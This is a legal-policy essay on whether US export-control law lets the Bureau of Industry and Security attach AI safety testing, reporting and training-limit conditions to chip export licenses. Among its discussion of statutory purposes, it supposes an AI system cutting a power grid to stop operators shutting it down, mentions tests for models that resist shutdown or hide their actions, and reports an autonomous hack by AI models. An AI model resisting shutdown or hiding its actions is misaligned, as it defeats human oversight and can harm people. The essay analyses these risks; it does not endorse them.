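# Can the United States Attach AI Safety Conditions to Chip Export Licenses Under Existing Law?

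## How the United States licenses exports of AI chips

A company that wants to export advanced AI chips from the United States to certain countries or buyers first needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that regulates exports of civilian goods with military or other sensitive uses. It can grant the license, grant it with conditions, or refuse it.

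Suppose a data center operator in Malaysia wants to buy 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The US official handling the case is concerned about what the operator will build with them, and wants the license to require the operator to test its most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents to the US government, and keep every training run (one continuous use of computing power to produce a model) below a fixed size. The export control statute does not mention AI safety conditions like these. Either the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose them under powers Congress has already given it, or Congress would have to pass a new law. This question arises only if there is a license to attach the conditions to.

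### What a license is and who decides on it

An export license is permission for a specific transaction or set of transactions. BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on licensing procedure, limits the license to the items, end uses and parties in the application, and a condition can narrow it further. The applicant is normally the seller, such as the chip designer or the company that builds the servers. The application lists the foreign operator as "ultimate consignee" or "end user", and the seller must tell the operator which conditions apply to it. An AI safety condition is therefore usually written for a company that did not apply for the license.

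BIS looks at the item, the stated end use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence on them. Within nine days of registering the application, it either acts alone or refers the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. These departments may review any application but can waive that right for routine ones. Each then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. Referral has long been normal. The congressional auditor GAO found that Commerce referred 83 percent of its applications in fiscal year 2000, and that those took 54 days on average, compared with 28 for the rest.

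When the departments disagree about a license application, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides first. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The Advisory Committee and the Board decide by majority vote, and the whole process must end, or reach the President, within 90 days. A department that appeals to either body must cite both the statutory and the regulatory basis for its position. If Defense wanted a new kind of condition, such as a cap on training runs, and Commerce did not, Defense would have to name the provision that allows it.

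The 90 days exclude some of the time spent negotiating. BIS can pause the count while an applicant considers proposed conditions. If it intends to refuse, it sends a letter of intent to deny, which must state the legal basis and any changes or restrictions that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and BIS may pause the count again to negotiate changes and get the foreign parties to agree to them. The Malaysian operator could therefore be negotiating terms, through the seller, before any license exists. Data centers have also had a second route since October 2024, when *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a BIS approval that is granted to the operator and replaces separate licenses for each shipment.

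### The statute behind the licenses

From 1979 the licensing system was based on the Export Administration Act, a temporary law that Congress had to keep renewing. In August 2001 Congress let it lapse for the last time. President George W. Bush kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions in response to an unusual threat from abroad. Routine licensing relied on these emergency powers for 17 years, with Bush and his successors renewing the emergency every year.

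Congress ended the stopgap on August 13, 2018 with the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (ECRA), which repealed nearly all of the 1979 Act and has no expiry date. ECRA directs the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether American or foreign persons move them. A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes an item's end use or end user within one country, as when the Malaysian operator sells its servers to a buyer in Malaysia. Under the U.S. Code section *Administration of export controls*, the President relies on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to carry out these controls.

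BIS has not fully updated its regulations to match ECRA. Part 750 still cites the 1979 Act and lists the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a reviewing body, though the government folded that agency into the State Department in 1999. These outdated references don't affect a license's validity, but a drafter who copies them may cite a repealed statute. The authority for a new condition on a chip license has to come from ECRA.

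### Why a chip made in Taiwan needs a US license

BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to assert jurisdiction over servers built around Nvidia chips, even if the servers never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, and a server containing them can travel from an Asian factory to Malaysia.

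The foreign direct product rule has two tests, one for how a foreign-made item is produced and one for where it is going. An item meets the first test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Leading-edge chip factories depend on American design software and manufacturing tools, so TSMC's AI chips easily meet this test. BIS expanded the second test to cover the whole world for advanced computing items in January 2025 and kept that scope in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

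The rule reaches far for a national law, but Congress has endorsed this approach at least once. The No Technology for Terror Act of 2024, which the U.S. Code prints alongside ECRA, applies the same two tests to foreign-made goods bound for Iran. BIS also enforces the rule against large foreign companies. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the German manufacturer Robert Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay a penalty of about $36 million for sending about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without a license.

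BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out extra checks for chip factories and packaging firms, to guard against chip designers who understate what they have ordered. The factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip, unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer or they can show otherwise in one of the ways BIS accepts. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS reduced those ways in November 2026 for some designers, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is located.

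A chip can be subject to the EAR without requiring a license. For example, a TSMC-made chip on its way to a German company in Germany is subject to the EAR, so BIS can forbid particular uses of it or particular buyers, but the company can ordinarily receive it without a license.

### Which chips BIS controls

Every controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The two that matter most for AI are 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers and other assemblies that contain them. BIS adds ".z" paragraphs to other entries to cover products, such as encryption hardware, that belong in another category but have the same computing performance. The present thresholds date from October 2023, when BIS revised its first AI chip controls, issued a year earlier, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to further restrict China's access.

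The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of neural network arithmetic. The factor of 2 counts each one as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS disregards the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for matrices that are mostly zeros.

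Nvidia's H200 performs roughly 990 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, which gives the same TPP. The formula includes bit length so that a designer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision.

A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter class, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the relevant chip area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The second test stops a manufacturer from selling the same computing power in smaller chips. Some weaker chips fall under 3A090.b. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and the Malaysian order totals about 790 million TPP.

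### Who needs a license in December 2026

BIS sorts countries into groups, including D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns), D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo), and A:5 and A:6 (allies and other favored partners). The rules for chips in the 3A090.a class and the servers built on them are as follows.

- **Destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5.** A license is necessary unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. China and Russia are on this list, and D:4 has long included Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In January 2025 D:5 had 22 members, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* names, from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe.
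- **Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau.** They need a license wherever in the world they take delivery. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had never stopped applying it.
- **Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.** BIS added these five on November 19, 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in which it writes "Super Intelligence" for AI, as recent official texts do. It exempted chips for companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in the United States, provided the exporter files certain reports.
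- **The United Arab Emirates.** In July 2026 BIS moved the country out of D:4 and into A:5 but kept the license requirement for advanced chips, as the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) records. UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies are exempt. Two Emirati AI companies on that list must become US companies by April 6, 2027 or apply again to keep their place.

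In the same November rule, BIS created a worldwide end-use control on data centers that supply large amounts of remote computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

A company can export a chip that requires a license if BIS approves its application. In January 2026, BIS announced in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it now reviews applications to export the H200 and similar products to China case by case if the applicant meets set security requirements. BIS can therefore put conditions on licenses for chips of this class even when the destination is China.

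For a while, the license requirement covered many more countries on paper. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and set a quota of 790 million TPP for each country in the large middle tier. Perkins Coie equated that quota with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The Malaysian operator's order alone would have used up Malaysia's entire quota.

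BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the worldwide license requirement stayed in the printed regulations for another eighteen months. In the summer of 2026, for example, the regulations still listed a license requirement for Japan. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the worldwide requirement. BIS also removed ECCN 4E091, the classification for AI model weights, so transferring a model's weights no longer has its own license requirement to which BIS could attach safety terms.

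The rescission limits where BIS can impose AI safety conditions, because a condition is a term of a license and BIS cannot attach one where no license is required. Under Part 750, if an exporter applies for a license it does not need, BIS returns the application with a note that no license is required. If a Japanese company buying 50,000 H200s for a site in Japan volunteered for every evaluation the official has in mind, BIS would have no license to write them into.

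The exemption for American companies leaves a second gap, inside the five newly added countries. If a US cloud provider orders the same 50,000 chips for a site next to the Malaysian operator's, the exporter can file its reports and ship them without a license. AI safety conditions on chip licenses would therefore apply to the local company but not to its American competitor, even if both planned to train the same model. That difference will be hard to defend on safety grounds, and the local company will point it out.

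BIS can quickly change which countries the license requirement covers, because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. The November rule took effect three days after BIS put it on public display. Under that rule, the Secretary of Commerce can designate further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. To cover the Japanese operator, BIS would have to extend the license requirement to Japan and give a reason that fits the purposes Congress set for export controls. For Malaysia and the other four, the reason did not involve how safely buyers train their models. BIS cited a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold to one buyer end up with another that BIS would have refused.

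## Whether AI safety fits the purposes of the export control statute

The risk of diversion may justify requiring a license for chip exports to Malaysia, but it doesn't explain why a data center operator there should test its AI models. A testing duty needs a separate reason, which must come from the purposes Congress listed in ECRA's statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811).

The statute's listed purposes cover weapons of mass destruction and sabotage of critical infrastructure, so BIS has a firm basis for conditions against those dangers. They do not mention AI safety. A condition against losing control of an AI system would have to rest on the more general purpose of carrying out US foreign policy, and the government would first need a foreign policy on loss of control. Conditions that protect a data center's local users from ordinary product failures have almost no basis in the statute.

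### What section 4811 allows

A statement of policy at the start of a statute usually guides interpretation without limiting anyone's power, but the last paragraph of section 4811, (11), allows the government to use ECRA's powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in paragraphs (1) to (10). Read literally, this would require every control to advance every objective, which almost no control could do. For example, refusing to sell surveillance equipment to an abusive police force does not advance military cooperation with NATO. A workable reading is that BIS must pursue at least one of the listed purposes and respect the limits in the other paragraphs. Attaching a condition to a license is also a use of ECRA's powers, so on this reading each condition must itself meet that test, even if BIS had a good reason to require the license.

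Paragraph (1) contains the main limits. The government must first consider the effect on the US economy, and may then use export controls "only to the extent necessary" on military or foreign-policy grounds. The military ground covers items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US national security. The foreign-policy ground covers restrictions needed to "further significantly" US foreign policy or to fulfill the United States' "declared international obligations".

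The military ground concerns the military potential of countries, which would not grow if a terrorist group used a Malaysian model to design a pathogen. A license condition against this danger would therefore have to rest on the foreign-policy ground. It would easily satisfy that ground, because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 already requires every state to maintain export controls against the spread of biological weapons to terrorists.

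The word "necessary" also limits how much a condition can require. The danger of biological weapons can justify testing the operator's most capable models for knowledge of pathogens, but not testing every small model or testing any model for biased answers.

Paragraph (2) lists the purposes themselves.

| Purpose in 4811(2) | Use for an AI safety condition |
|---|---|
| (A) Controlling items for use in weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs or deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure | The best basis for conditions on weapons and cyberattacks |
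| (B) Preserving US military superiority | Some support for limiting training runs, little for testing or reporting |
| (C) Strengthening the US defense industry | None |
| (D) Carrying out US foreign policy, including human rights and democracy | The most likely basis for conditions on loss of control |
| (E) Carrying out international obligations and commitments | A basis if the United States makes an agreement on AI risk |
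| (F) Helping US forces work with those of NATO and other close allies | None |
| (G) Keeping national security controls focused on items that could pose a serious threat | A limit more than a purpose, and one that advanced chips easily meet |

Paragraph (3) requires the government to keep evaluating how its controls affect US technological leadership and competitiveness, and to use the results to avoid harming either. In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the rule "risks undermining U.S. leadership". It could make the same objection to safety conditions, since the Malaysian operator might turn to Chinese chips that come with no testing requirement.

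BIS must weigh leadership, but it can still impose some controls that reduce sales. When BIS opened the way for H200 exports to China in January 2026, it protected American buyers by capping a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half of what customers receive for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If BIS would otherwise refuse the license for the Malaysian order, granting it with safety conditions gains American industry a sale of 50,000 chips. If BIS would grant the license anyway, the conditions make American chips less attractive without gaining a sale, and the safety benefit has to justify that.

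### Weapons and deliberate attacks

Help with weapons of mass destruction fits the statute's purposes best of the four dangers considered here. Paragraph (2)(A) covers "the release of items for use in" the spread of such weapons. In the November 2026 rule, BIS already relied on an indirect connection, in which chips train a model and someone then uses the model to do harm. Its examples were better weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, "targeted cyber-disruption", algorithmic theft and weaponized disinformation. That reasoning gives BIS a reply to an opponent, who could argue that the Malaysian operator wants its chips for commercial models, not weapons.

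In that passage, BIS was discussing companies from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. For a Malaysian company with no such ties, BIS would also need to find that outsiders could misuse or steal the company's models.

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure fits nearly as well. Clause (2)(A)(v) covers "activities undertaken specifically to cause" significant interference with or disruption of such infrastructure, such as a criminal gang using a model to shut down a power grid. The grid need not be American, because this clause, unlike the neighboring one on military programs, does not require a threat to the United States or its allies. Spying and data theft fit less well because they can leave the infrastructure running normally. A condition that requires tests of a model's hacking ability should therefore name disruption of infrastructure as the danger.

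### Accidents and loss of control

The words "undertaken specifically to cause" describe a purpose, so on any ordinary reading they exclude accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, a hack that Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* calls "inadvertent and autonomous". If a model trained in Malaysia broke into a power company in the same way and caused a blackout, nobody would have undertaken anything specifically to cause that disruption.

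A harder case is an AI system that deliberately cuts the power, perhaps to stop its operators from shutting it down. Congress did not specify who must undertake the activity, so BIS could argue that the system's own aim is enough. This argument is risky because courts are used to judging the purposes of people and organizations, and because BIS would have to make its case before the model existed. The military ground would not help either, since a system that nobody controls adds nothing to any country's military potential.

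BIS's examples in the November rule are all things that hostile governments or groups do on purpose. None involves accidents or loss of control, though BIS didn't present the list as exhaustive. Algorithmic theft and disinformation don't obviously fit (2)(A), so BIS already seems to rely on more than that clause for its chip controls.

Some safety conditions can still rest on (2)(A). When a grid fails, nobody knows at first whether the cause was an attack or a mistake, so BIS can defend a duty to report every serious disruption as the way to find the deliberate ones. A test of hacking ability can also fit, because it measures what a model can do whether a criminal directs it or it acts on its own. But tests that are only about control, such as whether a model resists being shut down or hides its actions from its operators, need another basis.

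Ordinary accidents and harm to local users fit the statute's purposes worst. If a chatbot gives Malaysian patients the wrong drug doses, the harm is serious, but it has no evident connection to US security or foreign policy. The human rights purpose in (2)(D) could support a condition against using the chips to track dissidents, but hardly one against a defective product. BIS made a similar distinction in November. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, from its new control on remote computing because they don't pose the same national security threat. Critics have long said these systems harm their users, but BIS did not treat that as a reason to control them.

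### The Changji Esquel case

The leading decision on how far ECRA's purposes reach is about a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. The US government had determined that China was imprisoning Uyghurs and other minorities there and subjecting them to forced labor. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put the mill's operator, Changji Esquel Textile, and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally may not receive US exports. Commerce concluded that Changji used forced labor, which the company denied. Changji and its parent company sued, and the district court refused to suspend the listing while the case went on.

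In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) explained why the D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal. Changji had a respectable textual argument that Commerce could not list a company for human rights abuses. Section 4813(a)(2) requires the Secretary of Commerce to list foreign persons who pose a threat to the United States, based on the policy in section 4811(2)(A), which covers weapons, terrorism, military programs and infrastructure. Human rights are mentioned only in section 4811(2)(D).

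The court relied on a different provision, section 4813(a)(16). This clause, at the end of the list of the Secretary's powers, lets her take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the statute unless the law otherwise prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the purposes in 4811(2)(D), so listing abusers helps carry out the statute, and nothing in ECRA forbids it. Changji's lawyers had conceded at oral argument that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers, which made it hard to argue that the law prohibited adding them to the existing one.

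Changji also invoked three standard rules of interpretation. First, it argued that by giving one set of reasons for listing a company, Congress had ruled out others. Katsas replied that courts give such inferences little weight when an agency has discretion to fill gaps. Second, Changji argued that the specific listing power overrode the general clause, but Katsas saw no conflict between the two. Third, it argued that the specific power would be pointless if the general clause also allowed listings. Katsas disagreed because Congress required listings for the (2)(A) purposes and only permitted them for others.

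Finally, Changji pointed to a pending bill, passed in different versions by the House and Senate, that would have added serious human rights abuses to (2)(A). It argued that Congress would not need to amend the law if the law already covered them. Katsas answered that the amendment would settle the dispute and require what the law had only permitted, and that a later bill is not a legitimate guide to what an earlier Congress meant. The same answer would apply to the bill that Law360 describes, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". If an opponent of safety conditions cited that bill to show that existing law does not cover loss of control, it would be very weak evidence under *Changji Esquel*.

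The court asked only whether Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit, which is an easy test for the government to pass. But Katsas also wrote that listing human rights abusers "falls comfortably within" the residual clause, which goes further than finding no clear violation.

### Human rights and AI safety compared

Under *Changji Esquel*, a danger outside (2)(A) may still fall within the statute. BIS can therefore accept that clause (v) excludes accidents and still rely on the foreign-policy purpose together with the residual clause to address loss of control.

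The analogy is weakest at the court's starting point, which was that Congress itself wrote human rights into 4811(2)(D). Katsas therefore did not have to ask whether protecting them was US foreign policy. The clause does not mention AI safety. In BIS's favor, it refers to foreign policy "including" human rights and democracy, and "including" normally introduces examples, not a complete list. An opponent would answer that both examples concern how governments treat people, and that testing software is a different kind of aim.

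A more serious objection is that the argument has no obvious stopping point. If the President can make anything a purpose of export controls by calling it foreign policy, the other purposes listed in the statute hardly matter. A license could then require a foreign data center to pay a certain wage or buy American furniture. BIS's best reply is that paragraph (1) still requires the restriction to be necessary and to advance foreign policy significantly. Unlike a furniture requirement, a condition that guards against a danger that could cross borders has a fair chance of passing that test.

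Commerce began stating in 2012 that human rights abuses were contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. It first listed companies on that ground in 2019, and it made a specific finding about forced labor when it listed Changji. BIS has no comparable record on loss of control.

### The narrow and broad readings

In *Out of Control* (2026), Teter argues that ECRA grants power only for genuine national security purposes. Teter mainly objects to the part of the foreign direct product rule that restricts sales to companies on the Entity List, which can cover even robot vacuums and old laptops. Teter relies on the rule that courts should, where possible, read a statute so that it does not violate international law, which lets a country regulate foreigners' conduct abroad when that conduct is directed against its security. Teter adds that under paragraph (6) unilateral controls should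 be limited to protecting specific US interests, and that paragraph (3) requires the government to weigh US technological leadership.

Loss of control would be hard to fit into this reading, because an accident in Malaysia is not directed against anyone. Teter also discusses a 2025 deal in which the United States suspended a rule extending Entity List restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, and China halted its limits on rare earth exports in return. Teter takes this as a sign that the rule's real purpose was economic. BIS could face the same argument about a safety condition if the government dropped it in return for lower tariffs.

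However, paragraphs (1), (2) and (6) all name foreign policy alongside national security, and the narrow reading, which is limited to security, would give the words "foreign policy" little effect. That reading is also hard to reconcile with *Changji Esquel*. And Teter is much less critical of controls on items that the government itself has identified as dangerous, such as advanced chips.

The broad reading comes from *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025), written after the Supreme Court told courts in 2024 to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Moloney examines the phrase "national security" in ECRA using dictionaries, Supreme Court cases, BIS's practice and the surrounding text. The phrase appears nineteen times, in connection with aims as different as stopping terrorism and staying competitive in world markets. Moloney concludes that courts will probably still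 let BIS define security threats broadly. Paragraph (8), which calls for a system flexible enough to address new threats, supports that conclusion.

It is less clear how much this helps with loss of control. The two Supreme Court cases that Moloney discusses most closely, on support for terrorist groups and on TikTok, both involved a foreign adversary, and an AI accident does not. But Moloney also cites scholarship that counts pandemic preparedness as a security concern, even though pandemics involve no adversary. An AI system spreading across networks beyond anyone's control is more like a pandemic than like TikTok. That makes a national security argument possible, but BIS would be the first to test it. Moloney expressly does not address the meaning of "foreign policy", the ground that a loss-of-control condition would mainly rely on.

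Moloney also advises BIS to cite the specific ECRA provisions behind each Entity List decision. The same advice applies to license conditions. A condition that cites (2)(A)(i) and explains how a test reduces the risk of biological weapons is much easier to defend than one that cites "national security" in general.

### What an agreement or a declaration would have to contain

An international agreement could supply the missing ground. Paragraph (2)(E) covers obligations and commitments under international "agreements and arrangements", a phrase broad enough to include non-binding ones. Paragraph (1) is stricter and mentions only "declared international obligations". A binding agreement satisfies both paragraphs. If the agreement is non-binding, BIS would have to show that the condition significantly furthers US foreign policy to satisfy paragraph (1), and the agreement would be good evidence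 of that.

The agreement's content matters more than its form. If the United States and Malaysia agreed that large data centers should report serious AI incidents to both governments, a reporting condition would carry out that agreement. A joint statement in favor of "safe and trustworthy AI" would do little to support a condition, because almost any condition, or no condition at all, would be consistent with it.

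The United States could also declare a policy on its own. In paragraph (1), "declared" applies to international obligations, not to foreign policy, so the text does not strictly require a public declaration. But paragraph (8) calls for a transparent and predictable system, and a policy that exists only in BIS's legal briefs would look invented for the litigation. The declaration should come from the President or the Secretary of State, who have more authority than BIS to state US foreign policy. Its central sentence might read: "It is the foreign policy of the United States to prevent AI systems trained abroad on US-controlled chips from escaping human control and causing serious harm across borders, and to use export licenses for this purpose."

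The declaration would also need to explain why the danger extends beyond the country hosting the data center, and how testing, reporting or limits on training would reduce it. It should address the harm to US competitiveness, which paragraph (3) already requires BIS to consider. The drafter would have to define the systems the declaration covers. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

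The administration's public position currently makes such a policy harder to claim. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of that order the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That remark did not set foreign policy, but a company challenging a testing duty would certainly quote it. The administration has a framework for advanced AI models, but as of October it had not released the framework to the public, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). BIS can hardly ask a Malaysian company to accept an unpublished document as the declared policy of the United States.

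## What the power to attach license conditions covers

A declared foreign policy would give BIS a purpose for an AI safety condition, but BIS would also need the power to impose it. Congress gave BIS a broadly worded power to attach license conditions. That power clearly covers where licensed chips are, who uses them and, for most purposes, what they compute. It less clearly covers how the recipient tests a model trained on those chips, and it hardly covers what the recipient does with chips bought elsewhere.

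### The words Congress used

In section 4813(a)(5) of the U.S. Code, Congress directed the Secretary of Commerce to require licenses "or other authorizations" for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of controlled items. Subparagraph (A) includes the power to impose "conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons" with respect to those licenses and authorizations. BIS can therefore address a condition to the Malaysian operator as well as to the American seller. It can also attach conditions to the approvals it grants to data center operators in place of separate licenses, because those approvals are "other authorizations".

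Congress required only that conditions be "with respect to such licenses" and did not list the subjects they may cover. BIS could argue that any term written into a license meets this requirement. A challenger would argue that a condition must relate to the transfer of controlled items that the license permits. The challenger has the better reading, because on BIS's reading the words would exclude nothing.

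Two other powers in the same list give some support. Paragraph (7) lets the Secretary require "measures for compliance with the export controls". If a license forbids the operator to move its chips to China, BIS can use this power to demand location records. It can't easily use it to create a duty to test models, because the test would then be both the control and the means of complying with it. Paragraph (16), the residual clause that the D.C. Circuit read broadly in *Changji Esquel*, can fill a gap in BIS's powers, but it doesn't authorize a condition unrelated to carrying out the statute.

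Section 4815(a) of the U.S. Code ties these powers to the purposes of export control. It requires the Secretary to set up a licensing procedure "in order to carry out" the policy in section 4811 and the requirements in section 4812(b), one of which is to maintain US leadership in science and technology. The procedure must also let applicants know why BIS denied a license, but Congress did not require BIS to explain the conditions it attaches.

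### How a condition binds the parties

BIS exercises the power mainly through section 750.7 of the EAR, part of BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. The exporter is responsible for every license term except those directed at another party. It must notify the other parties in writing, and the license can require it to get their written acknowledgment. BIS already treats reporting duties as an ordinary kind of condition. Section 750.7 normally lets approved end users on a license transfer items among themselves, but not if the license contains a condition that only the ultimate consignee can meet. The section's example of such a condition is a reporting requirement.

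Whether a license term is binding depends on its wording. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) distinguishes a condition from a rider. A condition is a requirement on the parties named in the license, and breaking it violates the EAR. A rider only provides an explanation or a reminder. If the official writes that the Malaysian operator "is encouraged to" test its models, the operator has no duty to do so.

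The restriction to named parties matters for data centers because a cloud customer may train the model while the operator only supplies the computing power. A testing condition addressed to the operator would not bind that customer. The drafter would have to name the customer in the license or require the operator to include the testing duty in its customer contracts.

Conditions can also lapse, so an official can't rely on a license alone to preserve a safety duty. Under section 750.7(i), once items can be exported without a license or under a license exception, BIS no longer holds exporters and foreign consignees to conditions that applied only because of the license. If in 2028 BIS took Malaysia off the list of countries to which exports need a license, the operator's testing duty could end even though the same chips were still training the same models. Violations from before the change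 would remain punishable.

### Who drafts the conditions

BIS issues the license, but any reviewing department can propose its terms. Before making a recommendation, a department may consult one of four interagency groups on missiles, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote sensing spacecraft. A proposal to test AI models for knowledge of pathogens could go to the group on chemical and biological weapons, known as the Shield, which the State Department chairs, but none of the four is an obvious place to discuss loss of control over AI systems.

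A department that recommends denying a license must cite a statutory and a regulatory basis, but this rule does not cover recommendations to approve with conditions. BIS can therefore add a new kind of condition to a license without anyone recording which provision allows it, unless the departments disagree and one of them appeals. Whoever drafts the condition should record the provision anyway, because BIS's lawyers will need it if a company objects.

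In practice, people outside Commerce may write chip policy. In a press release on the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had both directed the work on the rule and written it. The licensing procedure does not name Treasury as a reviewer, though BIS may refer an application to any department. White House direction is not in itself a legal defect, since the Secretary of Commerce uses ECRA's powers on the President's behalf. But Congress gave the power to impose conditions to the Secretary, so terms written by others take effect only if Commerce adopts them.

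### The argument from the power to refuse

The main argument for a broad power is that BIS could have refused the license altogether. If BIS offers the Malaysian operator a license with a testing duty, the operator can decline it and be no worse off than if BIS had refused. The power to refuse a license therefore seems to include the lesser power to grant one with conditions.

Congress accepted at least part of this argument when it wrote conditions into ECRA. BIS's letters of intent to deny follow the same logic, as does its power to ask a foreign government for assurances about end use when it would otherwise reject an application. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that ECRA authorizes BIS to set conditions for access to licenses. That is correct, but it doesn't settle what the conditions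 may require.

BIS has taken a wide view of the terms it can demand. Under the January 2026 policy for China, it presumes denial unless the exporter certifies, among other things, that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, a condition unrelated to how the Chinese buyer will use the chips.

The argument fails if it assumes that BIS may refuse a license for any reason. Congress allowed export controls "only to the extent necessary" for the grounds in the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, so a refusal needs a reason that fits the statute. BIS can impose a condition instead of refusing only if the condition addresses that reason. If BIS's only concern about the Malaysian order is that the chips will be smuggled to China, and the operator accepts location checks good enough to remove that concern, BIS has no ground left for refusal. It therefore can't demand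 a promise to test models in exchange for approval. If BIS would instead refuse because the operator's models might help terrorists make a pathogen, a test for that ability would directly address the reason for refusal.

The Supreme Court set a similar limit on building permit conditions in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). It accepted that an agency that can refuse a permit can instead impose a condition that serves the same purpose as the refusal. But it struck down a condition requiring the owners of a beachfront house to let the public walk across their beach, because the condition did not serve the purposes for which the commission could have refused the permit. The decision doesn't govern export licenses, because it rests on the constitutional protection of property, and a foreign company has no property right in chips it hasn't received. A challenger could still use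 the Court's reasoning, because section 4815(a) also ties licensing to particular purposes.

BIS requires licenses for Malaysia to prevent diversion, but it can attach conditions for other reasons because section 4815(a) refers to the whole policy in section 4811. Its legal position would be stronger if it first issued a rule saying it will consider the danger of biological weapons when it reviews chip license applications. The operator could then see that the testing duty addresses a real ground for refusing the license and was not an afterthought.

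### From the chip to the company

A condition must also be connected to the exported item, though the connection can be close or remote. The table lists five conditions that BIS might propose to the Malaysian operator, starting with the one closest to the chip.

| What the condition governs | Example | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | The chips stay at the named site in Malaysia | Very strong |
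| Who uses it | No remote access for foreign military customers | Strong |
| What it computes | No work on designing missiles | Strong if the banned use fits a listed purpose |
| How a model trained on it is tested | A test for knowledge of pathogens before release | Arguable |
| What the recipient does with other chips | The same test for models trained only on Chinese chips | Very weak |

A condition on location does little more than enforce the license itself, which covers a delivery to one place. In January 2025, BIS made a since-rescinded authorization for data center companies depend on their ability to verify, not just promise, that chips had not left the approved country. One accepted method, described by rebuilding.tech, was to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. Because signals travel at a limited speed, a quick response shows that the chip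 is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) also proposes telling recipients at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. This would inconvenience the operator but would be easy to defend in law, because it concerns only the exported item.

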